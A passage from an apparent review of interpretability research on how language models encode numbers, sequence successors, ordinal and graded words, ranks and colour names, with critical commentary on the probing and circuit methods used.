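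| Transformer | Every number replaced at random | About 0 |

They also prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading remainders. Their proof uses layouts such as one that places each number from 0 to 999 on a line by multiplying the number without its last digit by 100 and then adding the last digit, so 237 lies at 2,307. Numbers ending in 7 lie, on average, 7 units further along than those ending in 0, which is enough to create a pattern with period 10. But each group spreads over 9,900 units and the ten groups overlap almost completely, so a linear probe can do little better than guess. Similarly, the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the variation within each group obscured the pattern.

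The altered texts suggest what makes remainders readable. Swapping numbers between passages kept their order but broke their connection to the surrounding words, and the score fell from 85 to 29. The surrounding words therefore help to place a number, as seasonal words did for the months. Other numbers nearby also help, since the score was 45 with one number per passage and 77 with up to eight. The eigenvector explanation for the months shows why regular co-occurrence produces waves in the embeddings, but a probe may not be able to use those waves.

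The network's design also matters. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward past the layer, was enough for the LSTM to learn readable remainders. The optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85 with the Muon optimiser and 72 with AdamW, but AdamW worked better for a third type of network.

Probes of the transformer could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 and, less well, by 4, but hardly at all by 3, 7 or 9. The cycles evidently come from decimal notation. Fu and colleagues confirmed this by training transformers only on addition. Probes recovered remainders perfectly for 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were written in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 when they were written in base 15.

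How the tokeniser split numbers into tokens made a large difference in these experiments. When numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three, the networks learned clear cycles of 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the cycles depended on the optimiser and the random starting point, and the remainders were mostly unreadable. Only sums that span several tokens require the network to learn addition that wraps round, because each token of the answer starts again at 000 after 999.

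### One circle for each digit

The helix encodes a number's whole value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models instead represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They trained circular probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, then tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers. In most other bases, they did so for less than 20% of numbers. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value gave the right value for fewer than 1%.

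Llama's result is more surprising because a number such as 375 is a single token in that model, so its digits never appear separately in the input.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it and wrap round after 9. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", for example, moving the tens digit this way should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but its answer was close in about half. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in some other form.

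The digit circles and the helix are similar, and for the last digit they use the same circle. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's circle puts all the numbers from 20 to 29 at one point and then jumps 36 degrees for 30, while the helix's period-100 circle turns 3.6 degrees with every number. For the numbers 0 to 99, the helix's circle accounts for 97% of the variation in Levy and Geva's, so data that fit one will nearly always fit the other. A better test would compare the distances between neighbouring numbers. If the tens digit has its own circle, 29 should be much further from 30 than from 28 in that circle's dimensions.

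### Size on a compressed scale

Other research suggests that models represent the size of numbers on a logarithmic scale, as they do the durations, so 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) averaged the activations for each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then measured the distances between these averages. At every layer in the second half of both models, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted the distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the ordinary differences.

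A number's logarithm closely follows how many digits it has, so their effects can be confused. Cacioli separated the two and found that the logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation on its own, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected models' activations for numbers onto their first principal component and measured the gaps between groups of numbers around successive powers of ten. The six models they tested scored between 0.54 and 1.33 on an index where 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means linear spacing, although the numbers were poorly ordered in Llama 3.1 8B.

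A control test using strings of random letters, matched to the numbers in length, weakens the result for some models. In Pythia-2.8B, the letters had nearly the same order and spacing as the numbers, so length alone could explain that model's number line. In GPT-2 Large, the letters had almost no order. The scores also depend on how the line is chosen. They ranged from 1.15 to 14.87 when the numbers themselves were used to choose it.

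The compression may come from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^−0.77. A model with limited capacity would benefit from representing common numbers more finely, but the evidence is only correlational because Cacioli did not train models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

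The logarithmic findings are mostly compatible with the digit circles and the helix because they concern a different scale. The distance between 20 and 700 depends mainly on size, while the difference between 27 and 28 depends mainly on the last digit. Cacioli's test values also hide the short cycles, because all those above 15 end in 0 and so have the same angle at periods 2, 5 and 10. The study's failure to find such cycles is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist.

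Models also combine size and digits when they judge how similar two numbers are. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in these judgements, and the number of characters that would have to change to turn one number into the other explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%. 27 and 37 differ by only one character and share three of their four angles on the helix, so the circles could be one source of the digits' influence.

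The accounts disagree about the shape of the size axis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's first principal component is nearly linear from 0 to 99, whereas a logarithmic scale would reach its halfway point at 10. They looked at the first layer of an older model and Cacioli looked at late layers of newer ones, so both may be right about the models they studied.

It is unclear how much models use the logarithmic layout. Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" and shifted its activations along the direction that best predicted size. At layer 5, this changed the answer probabilities about four times as much as a shift in a random direction, though only by 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, shifting along the size direction had only 1.2 times the effect of a random shift.

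### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each contribute a little to the answer. This differs from the single, neat procedure for addition that a helix suggests, although they studied some of the same models as the helix research, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

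Patching experiments on Llama 3 8B showed that MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answers to arithmetic problems, and that about 200 neurons per layer are enough for each of the four basic operations. In plots of each neuron's response to every pair of numbers, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. It raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, the small contributions of many such neurons add up to make 158 the most likely answer.

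An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, though the researchers had first chosen the types by eye. When they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not fall further.

In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training. At earlier checkpoints, the neurons that would make up the final set already provided an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method, at least since the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic.

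This is closer to a lookup table than rotation is, because each neuron links an input pattern to a set of answers. But each rule must cover many problems rather than a single one, because the model uses 3,200 neurons to handle about half a million pairs of numbers with sums below 1,000.

Narrow rules can also work with a periodic code, since the code is how the model stores a number and the rules are how its neurons respond to it. Roughly, a neuron adds up selected parts of the activation and responds if the total is high enough. A neuron that reads the period-2 circle can detect even numbers, and one that reads the period-10 circle at 252 degrees responds most strongly to numbers ending in 7. Neurons can use the linear axis and the period-100 circle to detect ranges. For 27 + 37, the rules "ends in 4" and "between 60 and 70" would together identify 64.

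The neurons that matter most for addition in GPT-J behave much like this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to these neurons repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with combinations of waves at these periods preserved about 75% of the model's performance. The two research groups may therefore be describing many of the same neurons in different terms.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out one general operation. A rotation treats every pair of numbers alike, whereas a collection of rules may work better for some pairs than others. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama had plenty of relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

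### Clues from wrong answers

Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer is 833, for example, 823 is a more likely mistake than 834. A model that added along a noisy number line would tend to miss by small amounts instead.

Carrying may explain part of this pattern. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated the total value arriving from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1.

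Errors clustered where this value was close to a whole number. A model that estimates 1.02 as 0.99 will carry 0 instead of 1, and the resulting digit will be one too low. In the tens column, that makes the answer wrong by 10.

In the model's last layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible digit of the answer, and moved gradually from one cluster towards the next as the incoming value rose. Positions between these digits therefore seem meaningful, unlike most positions between weekdays. The researchers drew their maps with UMAP, which can distort distances, but the link between errors and carrying does not depend on the maps.

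Larger models make similar mistakes in long additions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traced most errors by three leading models of 2025 to misaligning the numbers or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. These accounted for 88% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors were largely independent from one such column to the next. If the chance of an error were 1% per column, a model would handle ten of these columns correctly about 90% of the time.

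In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that errors did not cluster around carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its wrong answers differed from the correct ones by only 1.1% on average. The model could apparently get a number's approximate size and a digit's parity right while getting the exact digit wrong, which is consistent with a code that has separate parts for size and for short cycles.

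However, two related Qwen models showed a weaker version of the odd-even effect, and small Llama and Gemma models did not show it. Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so the link to a cycle of two is still a guess.

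## Letters, ordinal words and ranks: one operation for "next"

In English, "June" follows "May", "sixth" follows "fifth" and "G" follows "F". A language model might store each of these as a separate fact, or it might have one operation that works out an item's position in its set, adds one and outputs the item at the new position. The evidence supports something between the two. Several models have a component that supplies the next item in many different sets, and numbers, ordinal words and months share part of a code for position. Days and letters fit this code badly. No published study seems to have tested whether models represent the order of ranks such as "corporal" and "sergeant".

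### Successor heads

An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes how much to take from each token, multiplies what it takes by a fixed table of weights (the OV matrix), and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose OV matrix turns an item into the next one, so that attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday".

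They used eight sets: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the letters of the alphabet, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Take the initial vector for a token such as "Monday" and pass it through the model's first MLP.
2. Multiply the result by the head's OV matrix.
3. Convert the product to logits, and check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day.

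A head's score is the share of tokens that pass this check, and a successor head scores above half. The researchers found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as the next best.

That head does seem to perform the step from one item to the next. When the researchers decoded predictions from the first MLP's output without using the head, fewer than 1% were the next item. Most were common continuations, such as "morning" after "Sunday".

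But the threshold is fairly easy to pass. Numbers make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could qualify without handling days or letters. The check also compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head doesn't have to favor days over other words.

The head does other jobs too, such as helping to complete acronyms. In a sample of ordinary text, about 38% of its benefit to the model's predictions came from passages where it supplied the next item in a sequence. In all 64 numbered-list prompts tested, it contributed more to the correct number than any other head.

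### A code based on the last digit

A single OV matrix could still hold a separate entry for every item. To look for a more general structure, Gould and colleagues tested whether a token's vector is the sum of two parts, one for its position and one for its set. They trained two linear maps to separate the parts, then combined the position from one token with the set from another. For example, combining the position of "February" with the set of "Monday" should give "Tuesday".

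This worked for all 500 pairs in the test. But the same tokens had probably appeared in other pairs during training, so the maps could have memorised them.

Roman numerals were a harder test because the researchers had left them out of the training. Combining the position of "VIII" with the set of "January" gave "August", and combining it with the set of "first" gave "eighth". Nearly all the combinations worked except those with I, V and X, which are also letters. V is the 22nd letter of the alphabet, and combining its position with the sets of "first", "Monday" and "January" gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February", as if only the last digit of 22 counted.

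Other experiments also pointed to the last digit. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the first MLP and found the direction that mattered most for producing each number's successor. On average, 58.5% of numbers with the same last digit had the same most important direction. The researchers call these directions mod-10 features. The feature for 2 is present in "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February".

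A linear probe gave similar results. Trained only to read the last digit of numerals, it predicted the correct position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens, which included number words, ordinal words, Roman numerals, months and days. Guessing would get about 10 right. The eight errors included January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

A cycle of ten suits numbers but is awkward for a set of twelve. The positions of January and November (1 and 11) end in the same digit, as do those of February and December (2 and 12). The feature for 1 behaved like November, and the feature for 2 behaved like February. The model therefore needs other information to tell all twelve months apart.

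Gould and colleagues then used the features to change an item's position. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head produce "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was higher than the old one, these changes worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when it was lower, because the head is biased towards items that come later than its input, and the mod-10 features don't account for this.

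The features could not steer days or letters. The steering experiments showed that both sets have an ordered layout in Llama 3.1, so models may encode their order in some other way. In the calendar arithmetic experiments, the numbering also made less sense for weekdays than for any other set.

A shared code for position also doesn't guarantee a shared operation for "next". When the researchers passed their combined vectors through the successor head, it gave the correct next item for 90% of the ordinary pairs but only 12.5% of those with Roman numerals. Some of the errors had the right position but the wrong set. For example, combining the position of "III" with the set of "one" produced "fourth" instead of "four". The head's operation evidently depends on details that a sum of position and set leaves out.

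### From a month to an ordinal word

A successor head increments an item that the model has already found. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) examines the whole process in GPT-2 Small, including how the model finds the item. It uses sentences in which people were born in February, then March, then April, along with matching prompts that use numerals and number words.

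For each set, they looked for a circuit, a small group of components that can do the task without the rest of the model. They replaced one component's output at a time with its average output on scrambled sequences. If performance stayed above 80% of normal, they left that component out of the circuit and tried the next. They measured performance by how far the logit for the correct next item exceeded the logit for the last item shown.

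They then ran each circuit on the other two sets. In the table, 100% is the whole model's performance, and a negative score means the model was more likely to repeat the last item than to give the next one. The control is a circuit that other researchers had found for identifying who receives an object in a sentence.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
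| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Control | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits for numerals and number words can continue a sequence of months, but the circuit for months is much worse at continuing numbers. This would make sense if months use part of the circuitry for numbers. Scores above 100% are possible because pruning can remove heads that interfere with a task.

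All three circuits include the same few heads. One in layer 4 detects items that appear in the correct order, and one in layer 7 seems to pass this information to the end of the prompt. A third, head 9.1, reads the most recent item. Removing head 9.1 reduced performance by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months.

Head 9.1 matters most for months, yet it does not seem to output the names of months. Lan and colleagues multiplied each token's vector by the head's OV matrix and looked at the five tokens with the highest logits. These included the next item for 87% of numerals and 91% of number words. For months, they included the next ordinal word, such as "third" for "February", in 31% of cases, and no other head in the model did this.

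Even this is an imprecise version of "next". For "August", the top three tokens were "ighth" (part of a word), "eighth" and "ninth", so August's own position, eighth, ranked above the next one, ninth. The head also favours ordinal words when the input is a number word. For "six", it ranked "seventh" above "seven", similar to the errors Gould and colleagues found in Pythia.

For most sequences, the correct next item became the model's top prediction only after the MLP in layer 9. Lan and colleagues think this MLP does most of the counting. It might also turn a position back into the name of a month, but nobody has tested that step in GPT-2 Small. If it does, the process would be similar to the one in Llama 3.1, where August becomes 8 and 14 becomes February.

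Llama 2 7B has heads with similar roles. Switching off three of them spoiled the answers to 37% of 43 questions about what month it would be after a given number of months, compared with 13% for three random heads. With the whole months circuit switched off, the model also failed all 50 two-digit additions. That is weaker evidence of a shared operation, because the circuit contains more than 80 heads, and switching off 100 random heads spoiled about a third of the additions.

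### Similar accuracy from different heads

A successor circuit found in one model may not exist in others. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B sequences of five items and asked for the sixth. OLMoE sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks.

Xu looked for heads that attend strongly to the last item shown, as a successor head should. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that best matched this pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same to five random heads from the same layers and averaged the results over ten draws.

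| Model | Accuracy | Top head's attention to the last item | Accuracy lost without the five selected heads | Accuracy lost without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 79% | 7% | 38 points | 21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81% | 98% | 81 points | 58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76% | 95% | 2 points | 21 points |

The three models are about equally accurate, but their heads behave very differently. The top head in Pythia gives 91% of its attention to the item before the last one, so it hardly matches the expected pattern. OLMoE has a head that matches the pattern closely, but removing that head and four others makes almost no difference. Removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowers OLMoE's accuracy by 58 points, and removing the same kind of heads lowers Pythia's by 28 points.

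In OLMo, removing the five selected heads reduces accuracy to zero, but all five are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage.

Despite these results, all three models could still contain successor heads. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, whereas Gould and colleagues chose them by their outputs, so a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" might not be among Xu's five.

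The overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on small sets, because 94 of the 118 possible sequences are of numbers. Only 7 are of days, 12 of months and 5 of ordinal words. A model could reach 79% without continuing any sequence of days or months correctly.

### Ordinal and graded words

Language models seem to arrange ordinal words along a line, though a model does not need this layout to supply the next item. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) plotted "first" to "tenth" along the first principal component of the embeddings in eight versions of ALBERT, a small language model from 2019. The words were in the correct order up to "seventh", but the gaps between them shrank, and the last three were close together and often out of order.

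Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested whether ordered sets share the same line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using digits, months and adjectives for size, from "tiny" to "gigantic". The directions that best predicted rank in the three sets were nearly at right angles. Each set was still ordered to some extent. The correlation between an item's rank and its position on a principal component was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months, which form a cycle and so fit a line poorly.

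This finding and the shared code for position in Pythia could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A code that repeats every ten places has no single direction for "later". Singh's probes also had very few points to fit, so two probes could end up with different directions even if the sets shared one.

Graded words such as "good" and "excellent" provide better evidence of a shared direction, although they are not a fixed set. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) proposed that intensity is a direction in the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) tested the idea on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, using three datasets with 185 scales in total.

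For each scale, they subtracted the vector for the mildest adjective from the vector for the strongest, such as "good" from "awesome". They averaged these differences to get one direction, then used it to rank adjectives in a different dataset, leaving out any scale that appeared in both. A direction based partly on words for quality could therefore be tested on words for temperature.

The best models put 70% of pairs in the correct order on the largest dataset, 75% on the second and 97% on the smallest, which had only 61 pairs. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from each model's best layer. Ordinary word vectors did nearly as well, at 69% on the second dataset and 84% on the smallest, so simple word statistics must already contain much of the order.

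Lin and colleagues usually got better results when they gave the model all the adjectives on a scale at once, as in "good great wonderful awesome". They shuffled the words ten times and averaged the activations. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models also represent the order in which a prompt mentions facts, as a chain with shorter distances between later facts. Without shuffling, a researcher could therefore mistake the order of the words in the prompt for the order of their meanings.

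### Ranks

The same precaution would apply to a study of whether a language model's activations place the military ranks "private", "corporal", "sergeant" and "lieutenant" in order, but no such study seems to have been published. There also seem to be none on the order of academic titles, playing cards or chess pieces. The closest evidence concerns whether models recognise ranks as a topic, how they treat people of different ranks, or whether they can tell the members of such a set apart.

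Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues directions found by sparse autoencoders, lists one in GPT-2 Small with the label "rankings or positions related to military or organizational structures". A language model wrote the label, and such labels can be wrong. Another direction on Neuronpedia is labelled as relating to military rank and hierarchy, but its strongest examples include a "Rank 4 monster" from a card game, the surname Rankin and "rank-and-file" voters. It seems to respond more to the letters "rank" than to military rank. Even an accurate label would only show that the model groups ranks together.

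*Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked five models to choose between people of different academic ranks, from undergraduates to tenured professors, who were requesting academic help. The models chose the professor in 1,309 of 8,288 decisions. One order of the options reduced the odds of choosing the professor by an estimated factor of 20 or more. The models clearly distinguish the titles, but their choices don't show whether they store the ranks on a scale.

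*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and used linear probes to read which piece stood on each square. The probes used 13 unordered labels, including one for an empty square, so they could not show whether the model places a rook between a bishop and a queen in value.

Ranks should be a harder test than letters. Children recite the alphabet, and printed lists repeat it, but people rarely list every rank from private to general. The order also varies between services. Merriam-Webster's *A List of The U.S. Military Ranks in Order* places lance corporal between private first class and corporal in the Marine Corps, while the Army puts specialist at the same grade as corporal, so there is no single "next" rank. A naval lieutenant is often equivalent to an army captain, according to an encyclopaedia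 entry from EPFL, a Swiss university.

Many rank names have other common meanings. "Private", "major" and "general" are everyday adjectives, and "corporal" also describes a kind of punishment. "King" and "queen" belong to both cards and chess, with different values in each. An ace can be high or low.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) gives another reason to expect a less tidy layout. The study examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three models. The activations formed clean curves when a token alone revealed its place in the order. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract the meaning of the text, the layouts had more dimensions or little clear structure. "Lieutenant" probably belongs to the second group, because its place in the order depends on the service.

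A model could still learn the order of ranks without seeing the full list. In another experiment, Singh trained small transformers on an invented order, showing them only comparisons between neighbours, like being told that a sergeant outranks a corporal and a corporal outranks a private. The transformers learned to compare distant items correctly, and their embeddings formed a line in nearly the right order.

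Singh explains the line with a simple model. Suppose the network compares items by their position s along one direction, and that training requires each item to be at least a distance γ beyond the one before it. Training also penalises long vectors. The shortest vectors that meet the requirement have no component in any other direction, and the N items lie at equal intervals around zero:

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i = 0 to N − 1

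In the trained networks, the items at the two ends were further out than this predicts. The line also got worse with more training, and Singh reports results from the point where accuracy on distant pairs was highest. The results show that local comparisons can be enough to produce an ordered layout, but ordinary text about ranks is much less systematic than those comparisons.

The differences between the services' ranks would make a good test for real models. A researcher could measure how activations change from an army lieutenant to an army captain, then apply the same change to "lieutenant" in a sentence about a ship. If the model has a general representation of seniority, the result should be close to "lieutenant commander", the next rank in the US Navy. A model that had only memorised the army's ranks would be more likely to produce "captain", which is three ranks above lieutenant in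 the navy.

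## Colours: text-learned similarity against human vision

Psychologists have measured how different red and orange look to people, so researchers can compare a model's layout of colour names with human perception. No such agreed measure exists for the distance between ranks such as "corporal" and "sergeant". The layouts that models learn from text agree only weakly with human vision, and mostly at the level of broad groups such as purples and pinks. Because colours shade into one another, unlike weekdays, they have also become a test case in a dispute about what these layouts consist of.

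### Eighteen colour names

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three language models with CIELAB, a standard colour space. CIELAB locates each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look.

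The human data came from an experiment in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips in their own words. They used 122 names, and the researchers kept the 18 most common, from "red" and "blue" to "maroon" and "aqua". A name's position in CIELAB was the average position of the chips that people gave that name. To get a position for each name in each model, the researchers put the name into 54 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations at each layer.

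CIELAB has three dimensions and the models have about a thousand, so the researchers compared similarities instead of positions. Eighteen names make 153 pairs. Representational similarity analysis ranks these pairs from most to least alike in each space, then compares the two rankings. The score, Kendall's τ, takes every two pairs, such as red–orange and red–green, and checks whether both spaces agree on which pair is more alike:

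τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The method does no fitting, so it can't create a match the way a linear probe can.

| Source of the vectors | τ | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words up to 1, 2 or 3 places away | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
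| ELECTRA (a similar model from 2020), best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.24 means that BERT and CIELAB agree on 62% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so the effect is real but small. Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that language models capture colour markedly better than simple word statistics holds for the raw counts but not for fastText, which did about as well as BERT's best layer and better than its average layer (0.19). Much of the match therefore seems to come from co-occurrence, as it did for the months. Size also mattered, since four smaller versions of BERT scored between 0.08 and 0.16.

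The models' colour similarities match human vision mostly at the level of broad groups. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the most distant colours include "olive" and "black". Within such groups, the models did not consistently reproduce the human order.

Similarities learned from text matched human vision better for warm colours, such as red and yellow, than for cool ones. The researchers suggest this is because warm colours more often belong to the objects people talk about, while cool ones are more often in the background. The match was worse for colour names that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better for names that describe many different things. It was no better for names that appeared more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow".

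The last column of the table comes from a second test, and its scores look much more impressive. Abdou and colleagues gave each chip the average vector of the names people used for it, then fitted a linear map from these vectors to CIELAB. The score is the share of variation the map explained on held-out chips, minus the share it explained after they shuffled the chips' colours.

This test gives little evidence about whether the layout is shared. Chips called "green" were in both the training and the test sets, so the map could learn where each name belongs, as a probe can for the seasons. The shuffled control does not rule this out, because it scattered chips with the same name across the space, where no map could fit them. A fairer control would have moved all the chips with the same name together, for example by swapping those called "green" with those called "pink".

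### Thousands of descriptions in several languages

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of colour descriptions. Five of the six models were text-only, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the sixth, PaliGemma 2, was also trained on images. One dataset held 8,521 plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages. Another held 21,364 more imaginative ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages. Each description came with the CIELAB position of its colour.

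The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a description. They then turned the distance D between two descriptions into a similarity, exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, and did the same for distances in CIELAB. After centring both tables of similarities, K and L, they scored the match between them:

alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. Most of the scores were between 0 and 0.2. In most of the study's tables, alignment peaks between layers 0 and 4, earlier than the intermediate layers given in its summary. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the peak was usually at layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before any processing. In the two large datasets, alignment then fell about 80% by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the late layers prepare the next word,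 for which visual similarity is not very useful.

Descriptions with a basic colour term matched CIELAB about four times as well as those without one. Basic terms are common single words for broad colours. The researchers used eleven in English, from "black" and "white" to "pink" and "orange", and twelve in Russian, which has separate words for light and dark blue. The table compares 2,916 English descriptions with a basic term and 1,761 without one, such as "dull teal".

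| Model | Best layer, with basic term | Best layer, without | Last layer, with basic term | Last layer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues take this as a sign that basic terms anchor a description to a region of colour space. A simpler explanation is that "dark green" and "light green" share a word, which makes their average vectors similar at layer 0, and both colours are green. A model that stored "green", "blue" and "red" as unrelated entries would still get a good score. Averaging all the descriptions that contain the same basic term, for each of the eleven terms, would show whether the terms themselves are arranged as they are in human vision.

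### Agreement between languages

Loyola and colleagues used the same formula to compare descriptions of matching colours in two languages, to see whether languages share a layout. The scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7. Depending on the model, they averaged between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal but only weakly tied to perception.

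The two ranges are hard to compare because the formula also counts each description's similarity to itself. Suppose a model stored n descriptions in each of two languages as separate entries, all equally far apart. The two tables of similarities would be identical and their agreement would be 1, even though neither contained any colour geometry. The score against CIELAB would be √(d/(n − 1)), where d is the effective number of dimensions in the table of CIELAB similarities. If d is around 5, which is plausible for a three-dimensional space, these equally spaced entries would score 0.03 with 4,677 descriptions but 0.20 with 122.

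This matters for one of the study's controls, which used random samples of 122 English descriptions to match the size of a small set of colour chips. The best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, barely above what unrelated entries might score. The researchers report near-zero scores for shuffled and random data, but the formula implies such scores only for thousands of descriptions, not for 122. They also found that both kinds of score rose and fell with the number of dimensions a layer uses, and attribute this to compression in the late layers. Some of that correlation could come from the formula, since activations that spread over more dimensions tend to be closer to equidistant.

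The link between alignment and performance is also uncertain. A linear probe on Mistral's activations sorted colours into warm and cool with 96.7% accuracy, but it could have done so by learning which words are warm. For Llama on the imaginative descriptions, layers with better alignment had more accurate probes, with a correlation of 0.70. However, only 15 of the 120 correlations tested were statistically significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The researchers did not change any activations to test whether a model uses its colour layout.

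### Why the two studies differ

The scores of 0.24 and 0.2 are not on the same scale, because one compares the rankings of 153 pairs and the other compares the sizes of millions of similarities. The list of 18 common names also leaves out the hardest cases, phrases such as "garden's darkest night" that have many meanings other than colour, all of which affect the phrase's position.

Context may also affect the scores. Abdou and colleagues got their steadier results by putting the colour names in full sentences. When they gave BERT and ELECTRA the bare names, τ averaged only 0.01 across layers. Loyola and colleagues used bare descriptions throughout, which may have lowered their scores. Running the 18 names through the newer models, in sentences and with both measures, would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

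Evidence is mixed on whether training on images helps. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference in preliminary tests of two models that also learned from images or video. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), a study of vision models, reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, came closest to human judgements of colour similarity among sixteen networks.

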